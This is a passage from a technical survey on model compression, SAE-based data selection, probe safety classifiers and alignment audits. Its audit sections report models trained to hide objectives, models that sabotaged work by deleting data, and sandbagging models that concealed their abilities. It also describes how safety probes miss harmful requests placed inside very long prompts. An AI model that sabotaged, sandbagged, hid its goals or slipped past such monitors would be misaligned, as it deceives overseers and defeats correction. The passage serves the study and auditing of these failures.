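In *What Survives Distillation?* (2026), Faumi and Sumanathilaka compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, which has 6 layers instead of 12. DistilGPT-2's developers began with every other layer of GPT-2 and trained the smaller model to imitate the original. Because the token embeddings stayed the same size, halving the layers reduced the parameters by only about a third, from 124 million to 82 million.

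On the name task, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 35.2%. Most of the circuit's 26 heads were in layers that the smaller model lacks, and no other head had started copying the right name. The researchers suggest that the smaller model may simply favour the name that appears more often, but they didn't test this. On the task with years, accuracy fell only from 94.0% to 87.3%. GPT-2 uses a head in layer 9 to compare the years, and the smaller model has a head in layer 4 with almost the same attention pattern (a correlation of 0.945).

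The year circuit shows that a mechanism can survive the removal of its original layer, so checking whether particular heads are still present isn't a reliable way to judge a distilled model. Perplexity on children's stories rose by about half, from 11.5 to 17.6, but that figure doesn't reveal that the model kept one ability and lost the other. The study covers only one distilled model, so it can't show whether the name circuit was lost because it is hard to fit into six layers or because it did little to help predict the training text.

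### Losses that an average hides

The same problem affects groups of people. If compression lowers accuracy from 80% to 50% for the 5% of users who write in a rare dialect, and leaves it unchanged for everyone else, average accuracy falls by only 1.5 points.

Pruning scores can make such losses more likely, because they are averages too. For example, removing head A might raise the loss by 0.5 on the 1% of samples in a rare dialect and have no effect on the rest, while removing head B raises it by 0.01 on every sample. Head A's average score is 0.005 and head B's is 0.01, so the developer removes head A. If none of the samples are in the rare dialect, head A's score is zero. C-SWAP partly guards against this by testing each class separately. It can protect a neuron that matters for only one class, but it needs labelled examples of that class.

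*Beyond Perplexity* (2024) measured the effect of Wanda on tweets in African American English and tweets in white-aligned English.

| Weights removed | African American English | White-aligned English | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32.2 | 21.8 | 10.3 | 1.47 |
| 50% | 36.0 | 24.6 | 11.3 | 1.46 |
| 60% | 53.1 | 37.2 | 15.9 | 1.43 |

The gap in perplexity between the two groups widened by about half, but the ratio fell slightly. Perplexity rose by a similar proportion for both groups, so this is weak evidence that pruning itself harmed one group disproportionately, and better evidence that it preserved a large existing disadvantage. Because the model was already worse for these users, the same proportional loss may be enough to make it useless to them.

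Perplexity also doesn't show whether the model treats people unfairly. A developer who has measured worst-group accuracy or the gap in interview rates should measure them again after compression, on the exact version users will get. Rare groups need enough examples in both the sample that guides the pruning and the later test. With only 20 test cases from a group, a 10-point drop is a difference of two cases and could easily be chance.

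## Can interpretability reduce the data and checking a model needs?

Pruning makes a model cheaper to run, but developers also pay for fine-tuning examples and for systems that check how people use the model. SAE features can help a developer choose or write a smaller training set, and probes can do some of the checking that would otherwise need a separate model. Published savings are often large, but some exclude the cost of training the SAE or running the model that supplies the activations.

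### Choosing examples that cover more features

Fine-tuning datasets can be repetitive, and the hundredth recipe for chocolate cake probably teaches a model very little. To select by feature coverage, a developer runs every example through a reader model, lists the SAE features that are active in each one, and looks for a small set of examples that together activate many features. Suppose there are five examples and six features:

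| Example (invented) | Active features |
|---|---|
| 1 | recipe, list, arithmetic, French |
| 2 | recipe, list, apology |
| 3 | arithmetic, French, code |
| 4 | recipe, list |
| 5 | apology |

Greedy selection always takes the example that adds the most new features. It starts with example 1, which adds four. Examples 2, 3 and 5 would then each add one, and example 4 would add none. If the developer breaks the tie by taking example 2, only "code" is missing, and example 3 supplies it. These three examples cover all six features, although examples 2 and 3 alone would have been enough. Greedy selection can therefore miss the smallest set, but checking every possible set is impractical for a large dataset.

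Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025) used a simpler rule in *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*. They trained an SAE with 131,072 features on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and sorted the examples by instruction length. Starting with the longest, they took every example that added at least one new feature. If they reached the end without enough examples, they cleared the record of covered features and went through the remaining examples again.

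For larger subsets, they also tried a similarity rule that selects an example if it contains less than 80% of the features covered so far. As published, this rule should exclude almost nothing once thousands of features are covered, because a single example is unlikely to contain 80% of them. It would then mostly select the longest instructions.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on subsets of two instruction datasets, Alpaca (52,000 examples) and WizardLM (70,000). They tested the resulting models on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that software can verify, such as using a word at least three times. The table shows the percentage of instructions each model followed, under the benchmark's looser scoring.

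| Selection method | Alpaca, 1,000 | Alpaca, 3,000 | WizardLM, 1,000 | WizardLM, 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of intention tags | 30.3 | 35.3 | 41.1 | 46.2 |
| Longest instructions | 35.4 | 43.3 | 38.6 | 45.1 |
| Longest responses | 34.5 | 37.1 | 40.3 | 43.5 |
| Greedy feature coverage | 44.9 | 43.7 | 40.1 | 51.0 |
| Similarity rule | 37.4 | 42.9 | 41.3 | 44.2 |

Training on the full datasets gave 48.7% for Alpaca and 52.0% for WizardLM, so 3,000 WizardLM examples came within about a point of the full dataset. The advantage of coverage over simpler rules is less consistent. With 3,000 Alpaca examples, choosing the longest instructions did almost as well. Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between the length of a text and its number of active features, so coverage may largely be selecting for length.

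The best result for 1,000 Alpaca examples, 44.9%, is also doubtful, because the same method scored 37.5% with the same number of examples in a comparison of two SAEs. The study also doesn't test a random subset, although a random subset beat the attribution method LESS in tests by Jiao and colleagues.

### Counting the SAE

Training on 4% of the data took more than 4% of the computing, because Yang and colleagues trained for 15 epochs (passes through the data) on the subsets of 3,000 examples but for only 3 on the full datasets. For WizardLM, the model processed 45,000 examples, counting repeats, instead of 210,000, or 21% as many. The saving in computing is probably smaller than this suggests, because the chosen examples tend to be long.

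The comparison also leaves out the computing used to train the SAE on 10 billion tokens. The full WizardLM run involved at most 430 million tokens, since the researchers cut off examples at 2,048 tokens. A model does about two operations per weight to read a token and about six to train on one. By that estimate, reading the SAE's training text once with Llama 3.1 8B took nearly five times as much computing as the full fine-tuning run it was meant to replace. The SAE would have to help with at least six such runs to save computing overall.

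A developer who can use an existing SAE avoids most of this cost. When Yang and colleagues selected 3,000 Alpaca examples with an SAE for Gemma, the score was 43.9%, compared with 43.7% when they used their own SAE.

### Writing examples for missing features

Selection can't help if no example in the dataset covers a feature. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, write new examples for the missing features. They collect a reference set of texts related to a task, then have GPT-4o mini judge which SAE features are relevant to it. They define

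coverage = (relevant features active in the training set) / (relevant features active in the reference set)

If the reference set activates six relevant features and the training set activates four of them, coverage is 67% and two features are missing.

For each missing feature, a language model writes a few examples based on the feature's description. The researchers show the model the two examples that activate the feature most strongly and most weakly, ask for more, and keep the new ones that activate it strongly enough. For a feature active on questions about whom to rob, the model wrote a question about stealing from a rich neighbour, which a classifier for toxic requests can learn from.

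The SAE had 65,536 features and took its input from the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Li and colleagues produced 200 examples for toxicity detection, 300 for reward modelling (predicting which response people prefer) and 2,000 for instruction following. They compared this data with the same number of examples from other methods for each task.

| Training data | Toxicity detection (AUPRC) | Reward modelling (accuracy) | Instruction following (win rate) |
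|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 39.0 | 62.9% | 1.8% |
| Full human-labelled dataset | 49.6 | 71.2% | 7.2% |
| Best rival method for each task | 58.8 | 72.8% | 11.3% |
| Examples for missing features | 62.6 | 76.2% | 20.3% |

AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, here out of 100. The win rate is the length-corrected share of answers that GPT-4 Turbo, as judge, prefers to its own. The lead in toxicity detection is within the error margins of about 4 points for each method, but the lead in instruction following is large. On a fourth task, steering a model's behaviour, the method also came first, but it used only three synthetic examples per behaviour, and some rivals' scores varied by more than 20 points between runs.

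Li and colleagues emphasise that their 2,000 examples gave a win rate comparable to that of 300,000 examples from Magpie, another method for generating instructions. But the 2,000 are only the fine-tuning examples, and the whole procedure needs far more data because the SAE learned from another 711,000 queries. Training the SAE took 4.41 hours on four H100 processors, or about 18 processor-hours, which is a modest amount of computing if it serves several tasks. A comparison using the same number of fine-tuning examples is more useful, and with 2,000, Magpie's win rate was 6.0%.

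One SAE can also help improve several models. In a simpler setup that trained only the final classifier, data based on Llama's features raised Qwen2 7B's toxicity detection score from 51.4 to 68.2.

In a control experiment on toxicity detection, writing examples for randomly chosen SAE features raised the score from 39.0 to 50.6, about half of the full improvement. Covering clusters of raw activations gave 45.6. Choosing features that were both relevant to toxicity and missing added another 12 points, but this gain may come from relevance alone, since the random features could include irrelevant ones. A test with random relevant features would show whether choosing missing ones also helps.

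### Variety and correctness

An answer of 33 to 17 + 26 could activate an "arithmetic" feature as strongly as the correct answer. Coverage measures a text's subject and style, so it can score a wrong example that adds an unusual feature higher than a correct one that adds no new features. Garbled text might score well for the same reason.

Li and colleagues rank their synthetic examples by how strongly they activate the target feature. This ranking doesn't measure whether an answer is correct or whether a preference makes sense. In one of their synthetic preference pairs, both responses correctly join two pieces of text in JavaScript, and the chosen one is different only in using the more common notation. A model trained on many such pairs could learn arbitrary preferences.

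The gains were much smaller on tasks where correctness matters most. Across three models, the synthetic data raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.5 points on school maths and by 0 to 1.5 points on programming problems. The researchers suggest the gains were small because features from one layer can't capture reasoning spread over many layers. Another possible cause is that the answers in the synthetic data weren't checked. A developer should probably remove wrong answers first, then use coverage to choose among the rest.

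Mislabelling the features did less damage. When Li and colleagues flipped 20% of the relevance labels, the toxicity score fell from 62.6 to 59.7.

### Checks that reuse the model's activations

Many AI companies run a second model as a classifier to look for dangerous requests or answers. If the classifier is as large as the main model, it can nearly double the computation each request needs. A linear probe avoids this by reusing activations the main model has already computed. If the activations have 4,096 numbers per token, the probe takes about 8,000 operations per token, compared with 16 billion for a separate model with 8 billion weights.

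Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate models to check Claude's inputs and outputs. According to *Exstill* (2026), which summarises published figures from several companies, these checks added 23.7% to the computing needed to run Claude. Anthropic estimated the overhead from the number of tokens each classifier would process in 1,000 sampled exchanges.

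The newer system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) applies a linear probe to Claude's own activations and sends only suspicious exchanges to a second classifier. It then averages the probe's and classifier's scores to make the final decision. *Exstill* reports that the system had an estimated overhead of about 1% on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic and refused about one harmless request in 2,000 during a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two overhead figures come from different systems and traffic, so the probe may not account for all of the saving.

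### When the input gets longer

A probe can work well on inputs like its training data and fail on others. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes mostly on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, with a harmful request placed before, after or within a large amount of code.

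| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe, best window of 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

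The linear probe failed because it averages its score over all tokens. If 45 tokens of a harmful request score 8 each and the other 899,955 tokens score −1 each, the average is still about −1. Taking the highest score would catch this request, but it gives a long prompt many chances to cause a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million gets a high score, a prompt of 900,000 harmless tokens has about a 59% chance of containing at least one such token.

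The window method calculates a weighted average over each run of 10 tokens and takes the highest result, so one stray token has less influence. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but required 22 times the resources.

Kramár and colleagues combine each method's errors into one weighted score, which counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Both Flash (2.04%) and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%) had lower error than every probe, including the window probe (2.64%), although they say at one point that one of their probes outperforms all the language models. The probes did beat Flash Lite, and they cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models.

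A low weighted error can also hide many missed attacks. The window probe missed 26.3% of attacks that developed over several turns, compared with 13.5% for Flash, but it raised false alarms on only 6.7% of harmless security questions, compared with 14.1% for Flash. Google has used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini, but the published error rates come from test datasets, so the probes may perform differently in use.

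### Sending only the uncertain cases onward

Since the probe is cheap and the larger model usually more accurate, developers can combine them in a cascade. The probe uses two thresholds. It allows a request that scores below the lower one, blocks a request that scores above the upper one, and refers anything in between to the larger model. The average cost of checking a request is

cost = cost of probe + (referral rate × cost of larger model)

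Suppose the larger model costs $0.001 per request and the probe costs $0.000001. Checking a million requests with the larger model costs $1,000. If the probe refers 5% of them, the cascade costs $1 for the probe and $50 for the larger model, or $51 in total. Cutting the referral rate to 4% would save another $10, while a probe that cost nothing would save only $1. The referred requests may be longer than average, and if they cost three times as much to check, the total at a 5% referral rate rises to $151.

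A cascade can't correct the probe's confident mistakes. Suppose 1,000 of the million requests are harmful, and the probe blocks 500, refers 400 and allows 100. If the larger model catches 90% of the referred ones, the cascade stops 500 + 360 = 860 harmful requests. The 100 that the probe allowed never reach the larger model. Lowering the first threshold would refer more of them, but also many harmless requests, which would take more compute.

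A cascade can still outperform the larger model alone if the probe is more accurate than that model on the requests where the probe is confident. Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade had a lower error than Flash alone when the probe referred about 8% of prompts to Flash. They also report that a cascade can beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost. Referring 8% of prompts should cost about one-twelfth as much as using Flash alone, so the larger saving probably applies to a lower referral rate or to shorter prompts. The error margins are wide and overlap, so the evidence for lower cost is much stronger than the evidence for higher accuracy.

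*Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) builds a cascade inside the probe, which starts with a linear calculation and adds more complex terms only when the result is uncertain. On Gemma 3 27B, this often matched the accuracy of the full calculation while using only slightly more parameters on average than a linear probe. In the dollar example, a cheaper probe saves very little, so such an improvement matters mainly if it reduces referrals.

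### When the activations come from a second model

A company can also run an extra model just to supply activations. In 2025, the Japanese company Rakuten deployed SAE probes this way to find names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in messages to its AI agents, so it could remove them before further processing. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes the system, which Goodfire helped build. Llama 3.1 8B processes each message alongside the main model, and a classifier uses Llama's SAE features to label each token.

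The probe reached an F1 score of 96%, compared with 51% when the team prompted the same Llama model to find the information. Goodfire presents this as evidence that activations contain information that prompting doesn't bring out. But some of the gain comes from training the probe on labelled examples. Goodfire estimates that the system costs 10 times less than GPT-5 Mini and 500 times less than Claude Opus 4.1, with comparable accuracy. The system still has to run an 8-billion-parameter model on every message, which a probe on the main model's activations wouldn't require.

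To protect customers' privacy, the team trained the probes on artificial messages and tested them on real ones. The SAE probes lost less accuracy on the real messages than probes on raw activations did, unlike in most earlier comparisons. Goodfire suggests several reasons, including the large difference between the artificial and real messages and the amount of Japanese text. In English-only tests on artificial data, the SAE probes had no advantage. The system also splits messages into sections of 128 tokens, which helps it avoid the problems that long inputs caused for the Gemini probes.

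A fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, was as good as the SAE probe at finding the exact boundaries of personal information and better at finding at least half of each item. For this task, DeBERTa looks like the better choice. The Llama model makes more sense if a company needs many different checks, because one run of the model can supply activations to all the probes, and adding another probe takes very little extra computation.

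## What would make an audit trustworthy?

The whole audit needs testing, as well as its tools. Even with a classifier that catches nearly every attack in a benchmark, an auditor can examine the wrong data, follow the wrong leads or draw the wrong conclusions.

### From a pattern to better decisions

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 50,000 past hiring decisions, and an auditor finds a link between an SAE feature for career breaks and rejection. The table lists kinds of evidence about such a finding, from weakest to strongest.

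| Evidence | What it rules out | Access it requires |
|---|---|---|
| A plausible pattern | Nothing yet | Some of the data |
| Replication on held-out data | A coincidence in the first sample | Data the search didn't use |
| Recovery of a planted fault | A method that can't find such faults | A dataset or model that someone can alter |
| A causal edit to the model | Information the model holds but doesn't use | The weights |
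| Retraining on changed data | Examples that resemble the behaviour but didn't cause it | The data, the starting checkpoint and the training code |
| Improved outcomes in use | A correction that works only in tests | Records of real decisions |

If the auditor finds the link again in 10,000 résumés that the search didn't use, it probably isn't a coincidence. But held-out résumés from the same source can't show whether the feature works elsewhere. Lee and colleagues describe a refusal feature that researchers found in chat-formatted text but that didn't generalise to ordinary web text.

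Planting a known fault in the data tests whether an audit method can find it. For example, a colleague might secretly change 500 decisions so that applicants from one town are always unsuccessful. If the auditor finds the town, the search can detect links of roughly that size, but this isn't evidence about career breaks. The test matters most when an audit finds nothing, because a clean result from an untested method means very little.

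The auditor might then remove the career-break direction from the model's activations and see the rejection rate for these applicants fall from 60% to 50%, which would show that the model was using that direction. Lee and colleagues warn that many such edits affect several behaviours at once, so the auditor should also check decisions unrelated to career breaks. To show that particular past decisions caused this behaviour, the company has to change them and retrain the model, as Xiao and Aranguri did with OLMo 2's preference pairs.

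The strongest evidence is that qualified people with career breaks now get more interviews, without new harm to other applicants. The company should use the old model on a random share of applications for a while, since a change in the job market could also raise the interview rate.

### Blind tests with people and agents

In a blind test, auditors look for a hidden fault in a model without being told what the fault is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models, which score answers during training, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. The techniques in the 2025 study included reading SAE features and making the model write the user's side of a conversation.

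Three successes in four attempts is encouraging, but they all involve one fault in one model. The teams also can't repeat the test, because they now know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* avoids this problem by giving the task to language-model agents that start afresh each time. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%.

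Interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data were key to the agents' success. However, Anthropic had used the same game while developing the agents, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

### When a good tool doesn't help the auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or criticising AI regulation. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on conversations that displayed it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either SFT, in which the models imitated answers that did not reveal the behaviour, or KTO, which also penalised confessions.

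The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it listed 10 guesses and succeeded if any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
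| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Completing answers whose opening words are supplied, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't need access to the model's activations. Without the helper model, these tools gave the agent no advantage over chat alone.

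Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between how well a tool works by itself and how much it helps an auditor. To test the tools alone, they gave each tool's output directly to a language model and asked for guesses. Some tools that did well in this test didn't help the agent, partly because it didn't use them. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. Some output was also misleading. Steering a model toward honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have, which the agent then investigated. In other cases the agent had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. For a model that cheated on programming tests by hard-coding the answers, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked only general questions about coding.

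Interpretability tools helped with some models. On models trained on documents and then taught by SFT not to confess, the five tools that use activations averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. Honesty steering lowered that average, and the other four tools averaged about 51%. On models trained with KTO, the five tools averaged 3.5 to 3.8 points below chat alone. In one group of trials, hostility to AI regulation was detected in 8 of 16 runs with SAE features, up from 1 without them, but two of the tools with a helper model detected it in 15.

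These results are good evidence that a tool needs testing with the auditor who will use it. They are weaker evidence against interpretability in general, since a more capable agent might make better use of the same features. None of the tools searches the training data, so the benchmark doesn't test the kind of data audit that might have exposed the planted behaviour directly.

### False alarms

All 56 models in AuditBench have a planted behaviour, and the agent gets 10 guesses, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models among five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other three sometimes sabotaged Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and the researchers hadn't trained them to hide it. An automated agent held about 2,100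 test conversations, and a human auditor had two hours to review the results.

The human auditor sorted all five models correctly, but the agent's summary and scores exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. The agent had usually flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but averaging thousands of scores hid this evidence because the harmless models also behaved oddly at times. The auditor found the other two sabotaging models by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. An audit should therefore report its worst cases as well as its averages.

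Two harmless models are too few to measure a false-alarm rate. An auditor who wrongly flags half of all harmless models would still clear both of them a quarter of the time.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test that went badly. Auditors had 160 person-hours to find which of five models were sandbagging, meaning that they hid their abilities during tests. Two models were sandbagging, and an opposing team had given harmless models distracting habits such as double negatives. The auditors flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the sandbaggers, so they were right about only one model in five. Flagging every model would have given two correct answers. Linear probes detected deception in one sandbagger, but the distracting habits also set them off.

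### How the fault got there

The way researchers plant a fault can make it unrealistically easy to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless habits in two base models of about 1 billion parameters each: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and produced 61 models, including variations. For each habit, they adjusted the training so that the different versions showed it about equally often. If the habit was then easier to detect in one version than another, the cause could be how the model stored it, but not simply that the habit was stronger.

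In most of the methods, the researchers took a finished model and trained it further on special data. In the most realistic one, they changed or added less than 2.5% of the preference pairs in OLMo 2's original DPO data and repeated the DPO stage. The habits in the resulting models were usually the hardest or second hardest to find by steering or with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

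The researchers also distilled the habits into new models by training these models on answers from the 61 models and some prompted ones. The new models showed the habits about as often. Activation oracles correctly identified the habit 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models but only 16.3% of the time in models distilled from them. When the teacher had learned its habit through DPO, the figure was 5.6%. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that special training data often has an unnatural style that leaves a readable trace, and that training a student on its teacher's ordinary answers doesn't pass this trace on.

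No training method was consistently the easiest to detect across habits and base models. Diluting the special data with an equal amount of unrelated text, which should make a habit harder to find, had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, accuracy fell clearly in two, rose clearly in two and hardly changed in four. Most of the best results depended on comparing a model with an earlier version that had not yet learned the habit, which an outside auditor may not have.

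AuditBench reports a similar result, although Sheshadri and colleagues didn't match the strength of the behaviours across models. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents and trained not to confess with SFT, and 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations and trained not to confess with KTO.

An auditor who recovers one planted fault, such as Bhalla and colleagues' goblins, has learned only about faults planted in that way. A planted fault can also be harder to find than one that arises naturally. Taylor and colleagues note that deliberately trained sandbagging may be harder to detect than sandbagging that develops by accident. The safest approach is to plant several faults by different methods and report the results for each.

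Planting a behaviour can also introduce an unintended one. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some of their KTO training examples ended with a user's message instead of the model's. This taught the models to invent replies from the user, which appeared in 20.3% of sampled transcripts. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. Otherwise, an auditor could have identified an altered model by its invented replies and never found the planted behaviour.

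### What a sample can miss

An auditor who reads only part of a dataset may never see a rare pattern. If a share p of the examples contain it and the auditor draws n examples at random, then

chance of missing it = (1 − p)ⁿ

A random sample of 1,000 examples has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of missing a pattern that occurs in 0.1% of the data. A sample of about 3,000 would reduce that chance to 5%. The prompt groups that Bhalla and colleagues used to predict behaviour from Dolci were often about as rare as this pattern.

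This assumes that the auditor recognises every example of the pattern. If an SAE feature is active on only one in five of those examples, the effective share is 0.02%, and the chance of missing the pattern in a sample of 1,000 rises to 82%. Reducing that chance to 5% would take a sample of about 15,000.

One example is also rarely enough to suggest an association. An auditor who needs to see at least five has a 0.4% chance of finding them in a sample of 1,000, and would need a sample of about 9,200 for a 95% chance.

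By the same calculation, an auditor who draws 1,000 examples, recognises the pattern whenever it occurs and finds none can say with 95% confidence that it is in less than about 0.3% of the data. The pattern could still be in nearly 800 of Dolci's 260,000 pairs. The sample must be random, because the first 1,000 rows of a file may all come from one source. Running the whole dataset through a reader model removes the sampling error, but a feature that misses most of the cases it should detect will still miss them.

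### What an audit report should state

A reader needs enough detail to judge both what the auditor found and what they could have missed. A report on the hiring model might include these entries:

| Item | Example entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Access | Weights and all 50,000 hiring decisions, but no pretraining data |
| Data sampled | 10,000 decisions, drawn at random from each year in proportion to its size |
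| Hypotheses fixed in advance | Rejection is linked to sex, age or career breaks |
| Baselines | Word counts, and a language model reading the same sample |
| False positives and misses | The search flagged 2 of 40 unaltered datasets and missed 11 of 20 planted links |
| Effects by group | Interview rates by sex and age, with the number of people in each group |
| Not searched | Résumés in languages other than English, and combinations of three or more traits |

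Fixing hypotheses in advance separates the three links the auditor planned to test from the search's other findings, which the auditor should report only as leads. The baselines show whether the SAE found anything that a search using fewer resources would have missed.

The false-positive rate matters more when faults are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 models have a serious fault, and an audit flags 80% of the faulty models and 20% of the sound ones. It flags 8 faulty models and 18 sound ones, so only 31% of the flagged models are faulty. Of the 74 models that pass, 2 are faulty. A pass is therefore much more reliable than a flag, and a flagged model needs a second, stronger test before anyone acts on the result.

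Auditors can easily leave out the entry for what they didn't search because it lists no findings. Without it, readers who see "no bias found" may assume that the auditor looked everywhere. In this example, the search missed more than half of the planted links, so even the parts it covered can't be assumed free of bias.

### What European law requires

Article 10 of the EU AI Act regulates the data that companies use to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems. The original version, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires companies to examine this data for possible biases that are likely to endanger people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to discrimination. Their data practices must also cover where the data came from, how they labelled and cleaned it, and what they assume it measures. The data must be "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible,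 complete and free of errors, according to the extracts in Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* (2025).

These provisions don't mention interpretability. A company could examine its data with an SAE, count words or have people read a sample. The provisions also set no minimum sample size or maximum miss rate, so two companies could both claim to have examined their data after doing very different amounts of work.

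The rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The earlier date would apply to the hiring model.

To compare outcomes by ethnicity or religion, an auditor needs to know who belongs to each group, but European law restricts the use of such sensitive data. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the amendments add Article 4a, which provides a legal basis for using this data to detect bias. This could make it easier to report effects by group, although a company still has to obtain the data.

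Technical standards could turn phrases like "sufficiently representative" into something an auditor can check. In Europe, this work belongs to JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Internationally, ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021) covers bias in AI systems, and the ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for machine learning. TR 24027 is a technical report, so it offers guidance and can't require a company to use interpretability or any other method.

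### Why public summaries aren't enough

Other laws require developers to tell the public about their training data, and Orr (2026) examines two of them in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*. California has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" covering twelve categories since January 2026, and the EU AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary". OpenAI's disclosure under the Californian law lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. Orr finds such statements too vague to show how a dataset might affect particular groups.

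A more detailed summary of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem. If a developer swapped the chosen and rejected responses in every preference pair, the sources, size, topics and licences would stay the same, and so would the summary. But a model trained on the swapped pairs would learn the opposite preferences. An auditor would need the pairs themselves to detect the swap. Auditors also need the documents to count associations and the weights to make a causal edit.

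Orr argues that knowing everything in a dataset isn't enough for accountability, because the contents don't explain why the developer included some material and left out the rest. For example, the way a web crawler chooses pages can favour older, well-linked sites in English. An auditor can find an association without knowing these reasons, but knowing them helps the auditor decide who should correct it and predict whether it will return in the next dataset.

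Developers have reasons to resist fuller disclosure. xAI challenged the California law, arguing in part that it would expose trade secrets. A federal court denied the challenge in March 2026, and the company is appealing. But an audit doesn't require publishing the data. A developer could let auditors run their searches on its own computers and take away only the counts and a few approved examples. The auditors would still need a way to confirm that the developer had given them the same data it used for training.
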